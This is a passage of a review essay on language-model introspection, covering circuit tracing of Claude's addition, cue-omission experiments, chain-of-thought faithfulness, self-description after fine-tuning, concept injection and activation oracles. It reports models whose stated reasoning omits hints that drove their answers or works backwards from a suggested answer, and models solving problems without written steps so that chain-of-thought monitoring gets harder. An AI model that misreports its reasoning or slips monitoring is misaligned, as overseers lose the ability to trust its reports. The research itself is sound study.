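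Jiahai Feng and colleagues got further in 2024 by training separate probes for different kinds of word, such as names and countries, and another that detects which words go together. Combined, these probes can find a fact such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe for that statement. But they can find only the kinds of fact that someone has trained probes for. A model that could put any activation into words wouldn't have this limitation.

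## Do language models describe their own methods correctly?

Language models produce sentences about themselves without a probe. Researchers can check a model's description of its method more directly than Nisbett and Wilson could check their shoppers' reasons, because they can trace the computation that produced the model's answer.

In the best-known check, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The model, a small one that Anthropic released in October 2024, answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3+5+1=9). Schools teach addition this way, but the explanation doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model.

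### Two paths to 95

Claude adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to "something near 36 plus something near 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals only with last digits. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by a few units without changing the result.

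The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which many people also rely on. So the first part of Claude's explanation is roughly right. The rest is wrong, because Claude gets the tens digit from an estimate rather than by carrying a 1.

To find these paths despite superposition, the researchers trained a *replacement model*, which imitates Claude's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of them active at a time. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They drew these contributions as arrows in an *attribution graph*, removed the weakest parts and grouped similar features by hand. To see what the addition features responded to, they tested them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

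An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested such hypotheses by changing features in Claude itself. For example, a graph suggested that Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first identifying Texas and then finding its capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features, Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

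The researchers tested the sum in the same way. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last digit. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate, though the wrong answers are harder to interpret. Claude might have got the 8 in 98 by adding 9 to itself, but when the researchers suppressed the 9, it answered 91, and adding 6 to itself would have given a last digit of 2.

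The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. A single structure therefore helps to produce the right digit in very different contexts, as Davies's condition of causal systematicity requires.

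### Why the explanation was wrong

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to calculate and to explain in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating the many explanations in its training text. It had to learn to do sums internally without examples to copy, because training only adjusted its weights to make the right digits more likely. Nothing in this process made the explanation match the calculation, and someone who had been to school but knew nothing about Claude could have written the same explanation.

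If this is right, a model's explanation will tend to be faithful when its method happens to resemble the one people usually describe. The obvious explanation of the Dallas answer, that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, would have been largely correct, although the researchers also found a shortcut that bypassed Texas. But that explanation might not have been grounded in the model's actual method. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it was trained to say so.

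The addition case is one sum in one small model, and the researchers asked the model an open question, the kind that misses much of what people know. The tracing method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts captured only a small part of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

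Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and concluded that these represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. To add two numbers, the models combine their positions using the "Clock" algorithm. A dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, shows the idea for last digits. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5.

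*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compares these accounts with a third, in which models use a "bag of heuristics", such as single units that respond when a result is divisible by 5. It concludes that there is no unified account yet. Its own experiments found separate circuits for different digit positions, which sounds closer to school arithmetic. So the explanation that was wrong for Claude might be partly right for another model. If both models had just learned the explanation from the same kind of text, though, the second would not be better at introspection.

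### The expert whom explanations leave out

Researchers can also plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it, much as Maier did with the swaying cord. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Before each question came the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. Each model also answered the questions without this sentence, because models sometimes choose X anyway. The effect of the cue is the difference:

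effect = P(model chooses X with the cue) − P(model chooses X without it)

The model then had to complete an explanation that began "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The results were as follows:

| Model | Effect of the cue (percentage points) | Explanations that credited the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | no more than 1.8% |

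In the first three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing the wrong option from roughly 22% to between 85% and 90%. Even the 6.43% for Qwen3-8B overstates how often the model acknowledged the cue's influence. The model always had to explain why it had chosen X, even when it had chosen something else despite the cue, and many of its mentions of the expert came from those cases. When it had followed the cue, it credited the expert only 3.1% of the time.

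The models didn't need to remember anything to mention the expert, since the sentence was still in their context. They resemble the students who could recall "ocean" and "moon" but didn't give them as a reason for naming Tide. However, these were small models, and their explanations stopped after 48 tokens. A longer answer might have mentioned the expert.

An explanation that omits a cause doesn't show whether the model used information about that cause while writing it. The model may have made up a reason from the question and the answer alone, or the cause may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models to test the second possibility.

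A simple probe could recover from the models' activations which option the expert had named almost perfectly (R² between 0.94 and 0.97), which is unsurprising because the option's letter was in the prompt. The probe worked almost as well on Llama-3.2-1B as on Llama-3.2-3B, although the cue affected the smaller model's answers less than half as much. How easily a probe can read information is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

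Eftekharizadeh next erased this information at one point in the network and measured how much the likely first word of the explanation changed. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28% of the effect of changing which option the expert named. Even this was mostly unrelated to the cue. When Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for which option the expert had named and repeated the whole procedure, including the erasure, the effect was 61% to 76% as large.

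Trying to find the parts of a network that matter to an explanation can also be misleading. In another test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the point where a model answered to the point where it explained. This changed the explanation's likely wording by 0.194 on the study's scale when the activations came from a prompt with the same cue, and by 0.189 when they came from a prompt in which the expert named a different option. The two numbers should have differed clearly if the copied activations had carried the cue into the explanation. Inserting almost any activations there seems to disturb the text.

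Only Llama-3.2-1B passed a test of this kind, on one of the two measures. But the edits that targeted the cue were about three times as large as one set of control edits and twelve times as large as the other, which could explain their greater effect.

The explanations may still have used the cue. The experiments edited only certain places in certain ways, and the information might have travelled by another route or in a form the edits didn't touch. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests have "not established" access. There is much stronger evidence that the explanations fail to mention the expert than there is for why they fail to.

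### Asking a model about its grammar

In the cue experiment, models had to explain why they had done something. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models can report which of two sentences they themselves prefer, which is an easier question. It covered 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters.

A language model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can measure its preference without asking it anything. For "she has gone" (S₁) and "she have gone" (S₂), the preference is

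log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

which is positive if the model finds the first sentence more likely. Probability alone is a poor measure of grammar, because a dull but ungrammatical sentence can be more likely than a strange but correct one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that the comparison is fair if the two sentences have nearly the same message, since the difference then mostly reflects grammar.

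Song and colleagues also asked each model directly, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. If a model's answers draw on its own preferences, they should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. The most useful comparison is with a model of the same design that started training from different random weights. This tests for privileged access, like the study in which observers tried to judge how much a stranger cared about kitchens.

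All the models did better than chance on both measures, so they understood the questions. But the two measures often differed on which sentence was better. The correlation between the strength of a model's stated preference and its actual preference never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from the similarity between models. Song and colleagues got the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a text. Some of these texts were random strings of words, so the models couldn't agree merely because they all knew the right answer.

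A near twin is a demanding comparison, because a model that used its own probabilities to answer would also predict its twin's quite well. But its answers should then also have matched its own probabilities closely, and they didn't. The larger models were more accurate when asked about the sentences than when judged by their probabilities. This suggests that their answers drew on something else, perhaps text about grammar in their training data.

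*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that Song and colleagues' conclusion rests on failing to find an effect. Song and colleagues accept that other models might do better, and the models they tested had no special training in describing themselves, which can improve self-report. But *Prompts and probabilities* suggests that, if the result holds, a model's stated knowledge of grammar may be factual, like knowing a bread recipe, and separate from the knowledge it uses to write. The model would then have both know-that and know-how about grammar, but would use only the know-that to answer questions about it.

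### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation that comes after an answer can't have helped produce it. But many models now write out their reasoning before answering, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*, and this text can be part of the computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it produces the next token. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can use that result when computing later tokens.

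*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the long side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. If it uses the 13 it has written, changing that number should change the answer. This is similar to Ericsson and Simon's case of someone who multiplies aloud and says the numbers they are already using.

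However, a model doesn't always use the text it writes before its answer. Barez and colleagues require, among other things, that each step make a difference to the conclusion and that the conclusion depend on the reasoning. Suppose the prompt about the triangle contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may copy the 32 and present it as its own result. The written steps then look much as before, but the hint has determined the answer.

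Researchers have repeatedly found that a language model's stated reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. Two older models often picked that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. In a later experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, models usually adopted an answer that the prompt gave them, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that counting how often a model mentions a hint can overstate how unfaithful its reasoning is.

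Researchers can sometimes check whether a model did the working it describes by tracing its computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to choose intermediate steps that would lead to it.

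Models can also write down a mistake and later correct it without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives a triangle's longest side as 16 cm and later uses the correct value, 13 cm. The model must have done some of the working outside the text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school maths problems often came with invalid steps, especially on harder problems, although the tests put no pressure on the models to hide their reasoning.

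Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve the problem without it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 finding that models struggle to hide what they are doing on tasks that require a chain of thought. But the range of such tasks is shrinking. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any steps, solve contest problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the ability to solve problems without written steps improves as models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to their design.

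## When can a model state what it learned only from examples?

Reber's participants learned from examples to sort strings of letters, but could say little about what they had learned. Language models can sometimes say more. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, each with a meaningless six-letter name. The function "rkadzu", for example, divides by 3 and rounds down. A training example might pair rkadzu(19) with the answer 6, but no example included the rule. The researchers then asked the model to define each function.

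The model defined most of the functions correctly without writing out any reasoning. In a follow-up, it even defined x + 883, which probably appeared rarely in its earlier training data. Its failures are harder to explain. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It also struggled with two-step functions such as 3x + 2.

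In another test, the model learned only the distances between an unnamed city and places at least 2,000 kilometres away. The test used five unnamed cities, including Paris and Lagos. When asked which city it was, the model answered correctly 56% of the time.

The fine-tuned model might have remembered some training examples and worked out the rule only when asked. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 examples into the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. That model did worse than the fine-tuned one on the functions and essentially failed on the cities. So the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the rule during training and stored it in its weights.

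GPT-3.5 already had words for "divide by 3" and "Paris", whereas Reber's participants would have had to invent a way to describe his grammar, which had no name. When Treutlein and colleagues trained models on a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models picked the right pair from a list more often than chance, but still did poorly.

### Naming a habit

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues asked whether models can also describe their habits. They fine-tuned models on choices that always favoured the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The examples never called these options risky, but the models later described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models learned to write insecure code, or to play a game where they had to get someone to say a secret word without saying it themselves.

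Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated these experiments with open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters (*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, 2025). With the fullest training, every test answer from the risk-trained model reflected its habit, and 82% of answers from the model that wrote insecure code reflected its own habit. The score in the word game was 72% for one secret word and 68% for another. Many of the questions were easy, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

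Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that such fine-tuning often does little more than add a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's activations. The vector pushes the model towards a concept it already had. In a model trained to avoid risk, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". A push towards caution makes both careful choices and the word "cautious" more likely, so the model can describe its habit without examining its choices.

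On this account the report is weakly grounded, because the habit and the description have the same cause. But the report doesn't show that the model can inspect its habits in general. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and that adding one vector to a model did little to make it report the other habit.

Conditional habits seem harder for models to report. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model followed the trigger almost perfectly in new cases, but was worse at saying whether it had a trigger than it had been before training. Betley and colleagues had earlier got better results on this test, so the failure may depend on the model or the training method.

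### Random preferences

No existing word describes a preference made up of several random numbers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 such preferences, using the same kind of formula that psychologists use to study how people choose homes. Each preference belonged to an invented buyer with a different type of purchase. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. For each buyer, five attributes had random weights between −100 and 100.

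To compare two condos, each attribute first has to be put on a scale from 0 to 1. If floor areas run from 500 to 1,500 square feet, a condo of 900 square feet scores (900 − 500)/(1,500 − 500) = 0.4. As in the homes example, a condo's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose Macbeth's weights and the scores of two condos are as follows:

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B |
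| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor area | −60 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ceiling height | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Quiet | −35 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Walkability | 45 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Condo A scores −24 + 30 + 16 − 7 + 31.5 = 46.5, and condo B scores −54 + 50 + 10 − 21 + 18 = 3, so Macbeth chooses A, though most buyers would prefer B's extra space and quiet. The training example contains the two descriptions and the answer "A", but not the weights.

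The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each buyer. They then inferred each model's preference weights from its answers to new choices. The inferred weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

In separate conversations, the researchers told each model to imagine being Macbeth and say how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model couldn't look back at its choices, because none of them were in the conversation. The stated weights correlated with those behind the model's choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this fine-tuning, the original models' answers correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense as the main explanation.

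Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the 0.80 that people reached in one of the homes studies. The same training also raised the correlation for buyers who had no assigned preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second improvement is harder to interpret, because a model can use the same common sense about what Jean Valjean would like to choose for him and to describe his taste.

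### Reports that came later than the skill

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) investigated why a model trained only to choose would be able to report its preferences. They repeated the experiment with open models so that they could examine the networks during training. They used five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*, and left each model's original weights unchanged.

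They tracked two correlations. *Decision performance* compares the intended preferences with those inferred from the model's choices, and *faithfulness* compares the inferred preferences with the ones the model states. Models of all sizes reached a decision performance of about 0.9. But only the largest began to give accurate reports of the random preferences. In a version of it with better training settings, the scores were:

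| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had no training in self-report at either point. But the researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of the two scores at step 2,000. They therefore chose this run partly because its reports were accurate, and a typical run might do less well.

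When the model could write out its reasoning before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have worked through a few hypothetical choices and inferred its preferences from those, as an outside observer would. If so, the model at training step 1,000 could already work out its preferences indirectly, but not without writing out its reasoning first.

Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter layer by layer, starting from either end of the 64-layer network, to find out what had changed between the two steps. They recorded the layer at which half of the adapter's effect on the model's choices and reports had disappeared. This layer was five or six layers earlier in the faithful model than in the unfaithful one, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers.

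The layer where a preference first appears could matter because a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Suppose a network forms verbal descriptions mainly in its middle layers. A preference that first appears in later layers can still affect the choice between "A" and "B", but the middle layers cannot use it to form a description. The researchers hypothesize that faithful reports begin once the preference appears early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for describing things to use it.

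They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which chose well after normal training but couldn't report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, it reported them much better and still chose well. Training fewer layers also means training fewer weights, so they also tried training only the later layers, and faithfulness was around zero or negative. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar with a different model, which could answer questions about the function 3x + 2 when they trained a single early layer, but hardly ever when they trained all the layers.

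The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with clearly negative faithfulness scores, meaning they tended to report the opposite of their preferences. For example, a model that chose noisy hotels might report a preference for quiet ones. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this, but they speculate that it happens when preferences are stored in later layers, because the 14-billion-parameter model also scored below zero when training could change its later layers.

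They also tested Gemma-4, another family of models. Only the 31-billion-parameter version ever combined good choices with faithful reports, and the faithful adapter they examined again relied on earlier layers. Within a run, faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low, rather than lagging behind as it had with Qwen3. The delay may therefore be peculiar to Qwen3, while the link with early layers has more support.

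### Do the choice and the report have the same cause?

A faithful report may still not be grounded in the mechanism that produces the model's choices. Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence that choices and reports share a mechanism by training small adapters, each on a single new buyer. In each of 32 pairs, one adapter was built on the unfaithful model from step 1,000 and the other on the faithful model from step 3,000. Both kinds of adapter produced good choices, but only those built on the faithful model produced accurate reports of them.

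For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. They compared the two lists of scores using *attribution similarity*, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if no part matters for both. With three parts, scores of (4, 2, 0) for choosing and (2, 1, 0) for reporting would have a similarity of 1. If the scores for reporting were (0, 0, 3), the similarity would be 0.

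The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both reports and choices. In the unfaithful ones, it mattered most at layer 38 for reports but layer 49 for choices. This fits the idea that the preference came too late in the network for the model to put it into words.

These scores only estimate causes, so the researchers also switched parts of the adapters on and off. They turned on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect. This is good evidence that choices and reports depend on many of the same parts in faithful adapters.

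However, all 32 faithful adapters were on one version of the model and all 32 unfaithful ones were on another, so the gap could reflect some other effect of longer training. When the researchers compared 100 buyers within the step-1,000 model, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only 0.20, barely distinguishable from zero. The method is attractive because it could work without anyone understanding the report, but the scores of the faithful and unfaithful groups overlap, so it can't yet be used to tell whether a particular model's report deserves trust.

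### Noticing a planted thought

Other experiments test whether a model can report what is happening in its activations at the moment, rather than a lasting preference. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by *concept injection*. To plant the thought of bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread, subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference while the model answered a new question. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

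When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named it about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable. In one of its many failures, when the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

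Lindsey set four criteria for introspection. The report must be faithful and grounded, the model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output, and the model must have registered its state in some way before putting it into words. The last criterion excludes a model that starts a reply with "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because someone has stimulated that concept. The models that called themselves cautious may have been doing something similar. This kind of response helps a model less when it is asked whether it has an injected thought, because it has to say yes before it names the concept, but Lindsey accepts that such answers are only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

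Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. The experimenter put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If the experimenter also added the concept of bread to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The people with the swapped photographs also defended choices they hadn't made, but the model's answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

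In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how detection works in an open model, Gemma 3 27B. One set of features responds to many kinds of unusual activations and suppresses a second set, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that separate components affect whether a model reports a change and where it says the change is. With the first switched off, supplying the location wasn't enough to make the model report the change.

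Some of the model's failures to report came from a habit of denial. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activation that leads the model to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training taught the model to deny having thoughts. If they are right, better questioning alone wouldn't have shown how much it could detect.

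Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had been changed, and they did no better than chance. Yet in two of them, a probe could detect the change from the activations with 96% and 75% accuracy. One model gave the same answer every time but was less confident after a real change. Comparing its confidence in altered and unaltered runs would identify the altered one about 65% of the time. A model fine-tuned for the task correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. The eight models may have done worse than Macar and colleagues' model because they are smaller, but the two studies also changed the activations in different ways.

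In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, through its original training. They altered the model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. As in the experiment with random preferences, the network had the information well before it could report it. But a probe identified the altered sentence 37% of the time even in an untrained network, so an alteration this strong leaves an obvious trace, and reporting that trace requires much less than explaining a decision does.

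Asking about a passing state can also change it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes to track states such as happiness and interest in eight models, and asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9. Asking for a rating shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Even where ratings and probes agreed significantly, probe readings taken before the question explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken just after it. A model's rating of its current state may therefore reflect the state that the question produced.

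### Is this introspection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning that the answer mustn't be available in the input. The second is *second-order computation*, meaning that the report has to come from a representation of the model's own state, such as "I guessed that answer", and not just from the state itself.

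Some well-known experiments fail the first condition. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels, and it learned to predict the labels of others, apparently by monitoring its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the fixed lists of numbers that represent each word before the network processes it, and these classifiers did as well as the model. The groups evidently reflected a property of the sentences that an outsider could also detect.

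Concept injection meets the first condition, because the planted concept doesn't appear in the text. Singh and colleagues doubt that it meets the second, since a model might detect that something is odd without recognising that its activations have changed. They added a "gaslight" control, which left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed the usual test, but they often reported an injected thought here too. Even when they could answer that the prompt had influenced them, they couldn't distinguish this from injection. Macar and colleagues found features that respond to many kinds of unusual activations, which seems to fit Singh and colleagues' suggestion that models detect only that something is odd.

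Singh and colleagues couldn't run this control on the Claude models that Lindsey had tested. They also acknowledge that a model might monitor its thoughts without knowing where they came from, much as a person can notice a tune in their head without knowing what put it there. So neither failing nor passing the gaslight test would prove whether a model can introspect. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a model's activations exceeded a certain size might detect injections reliably, but few people would call that introspection. The program might be good enough for someone who only wants accurate reports, though it couldn't answer any other question about the model.

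The experiments with random preferences meet the first condition fairly well, because nothing in the prompt reveals what Macbeth likes. But a correct report may just repeat a stored fact about oneself. While learning to choose for Macbeth, a model might also have stored something like "Macbeth dislikes large condos", which it could repeat without using whatever produces the choices. Similarly, people can know that they snore without ever having heard themselves. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and say that they didn't test whether their models were introspecting. The models were also speaking for a character, so they may have been recalling facts about Macbeth rather than about themselves.

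A model's stored description of its own behaviour can go out of date, so one test is to change the behaviour and check whether the description changes too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them behave harmfully, and later on data that reversed this. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than after the second, so their descriptions changed along with their behaviour. But each round of training could have changed the behaviour and the description separately.

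A more direct test is to change the cause inside the network. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) did this with simple signals, such as the activation of a single unit. It found that ordinary training on correct reports leads to "causal bypass", in which a model's report depends on something that is only correlated with the signal. Training models to report values that the researchers had altered made the reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. For Macbeth, the equivalent would be to intervene in the network to reverse his dislike of quiet, then check whether he both chooses quieter condos and reports wanting them.

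## Can a model be trained to put activations into words?

Some models report what they have learned without being trained to, but unreliably. A more direct approach is to train a *verbalizer*, a model that turns activations into sentences. Unlike a probe, a good verbalizer could answer new questions or mention something that nobody thought to ask about.

Training examples are hard to find because nobody can look at an activation and write down the correct description. Some researchers train only on activations they already know something about. Others train without correct descriptions and judge each description the model writes by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

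### Questions with known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model it reads, called the target, with an adapter added. To find out whether a film review is favourable, for instance, the researchers run the target on the review and record its activations at a few tokens. They then give the oracle a prompt that contains the same number of placeholders and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, they add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at one of the placeholders:

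new h = h + |h| · v/|v|

The bars mean the length of a list of numbers when it is drawn as an arrow. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, v is scaled down to length 10 before the addition so that it doesn't overwhelm the oracle's own activations. The oracle's input never includes the review itself.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the target was told to play a part, such as a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about how the assistant was behaving. Others were yes-or-no questions about short texts. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations were recorded. Any text can supply examples of this type. Training took only 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

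An oracle trained this way might reconstruct the target's text from the activations and then answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) therefore recommends tests that are hard for a monitor that sees only the text. Karvonen and colleagues ran one such test, using models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model.

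They also fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then recorded activations while a model read only "My name is" and one of the names. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time when asked for the person's favourite food and similar facts, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right about 35% of the time. The fine-tuned models themselves were right over 80% of the time when asked directly. If a model will answer, asking it may work much better than reading its activations. The activations may also not have contained facts like the favourite food at all, because the model had read only the name.

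### Explaining oneself and explaining others

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about how a network works. They got the correct answers by running experiments on the network. In one task, the model had to describe what kind of input, such as city names, activates a given feature. In another, it had to predict how the network would continue "Paris is the capital of" if someone replaced some of the activations for "Paris" with those for "Rome". In a third, it had to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the network's answer.

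For the two prediction tasks, the researchers compared a model trained to explain itself with a different model trained to explain it. The target was Qwen3-8B, and the scores show how often the whole prediction was correct:

| Model making the prediction | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on itself | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
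| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The researchers chose questions so that removing the hint would change the untrained model's answer about half the time, but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. In this it resembled the models that hardly ever gave the expert's opinion as a reason for their answers. Training largely corrected this underestimate.

Models also tended to describe their own features better than other models did. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for describing features of its own that it hadn't trained on. For those same features, Qwen3-8B scored 70 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74. Llama-3.1-8B also reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, with only 0.8% of the training examples.

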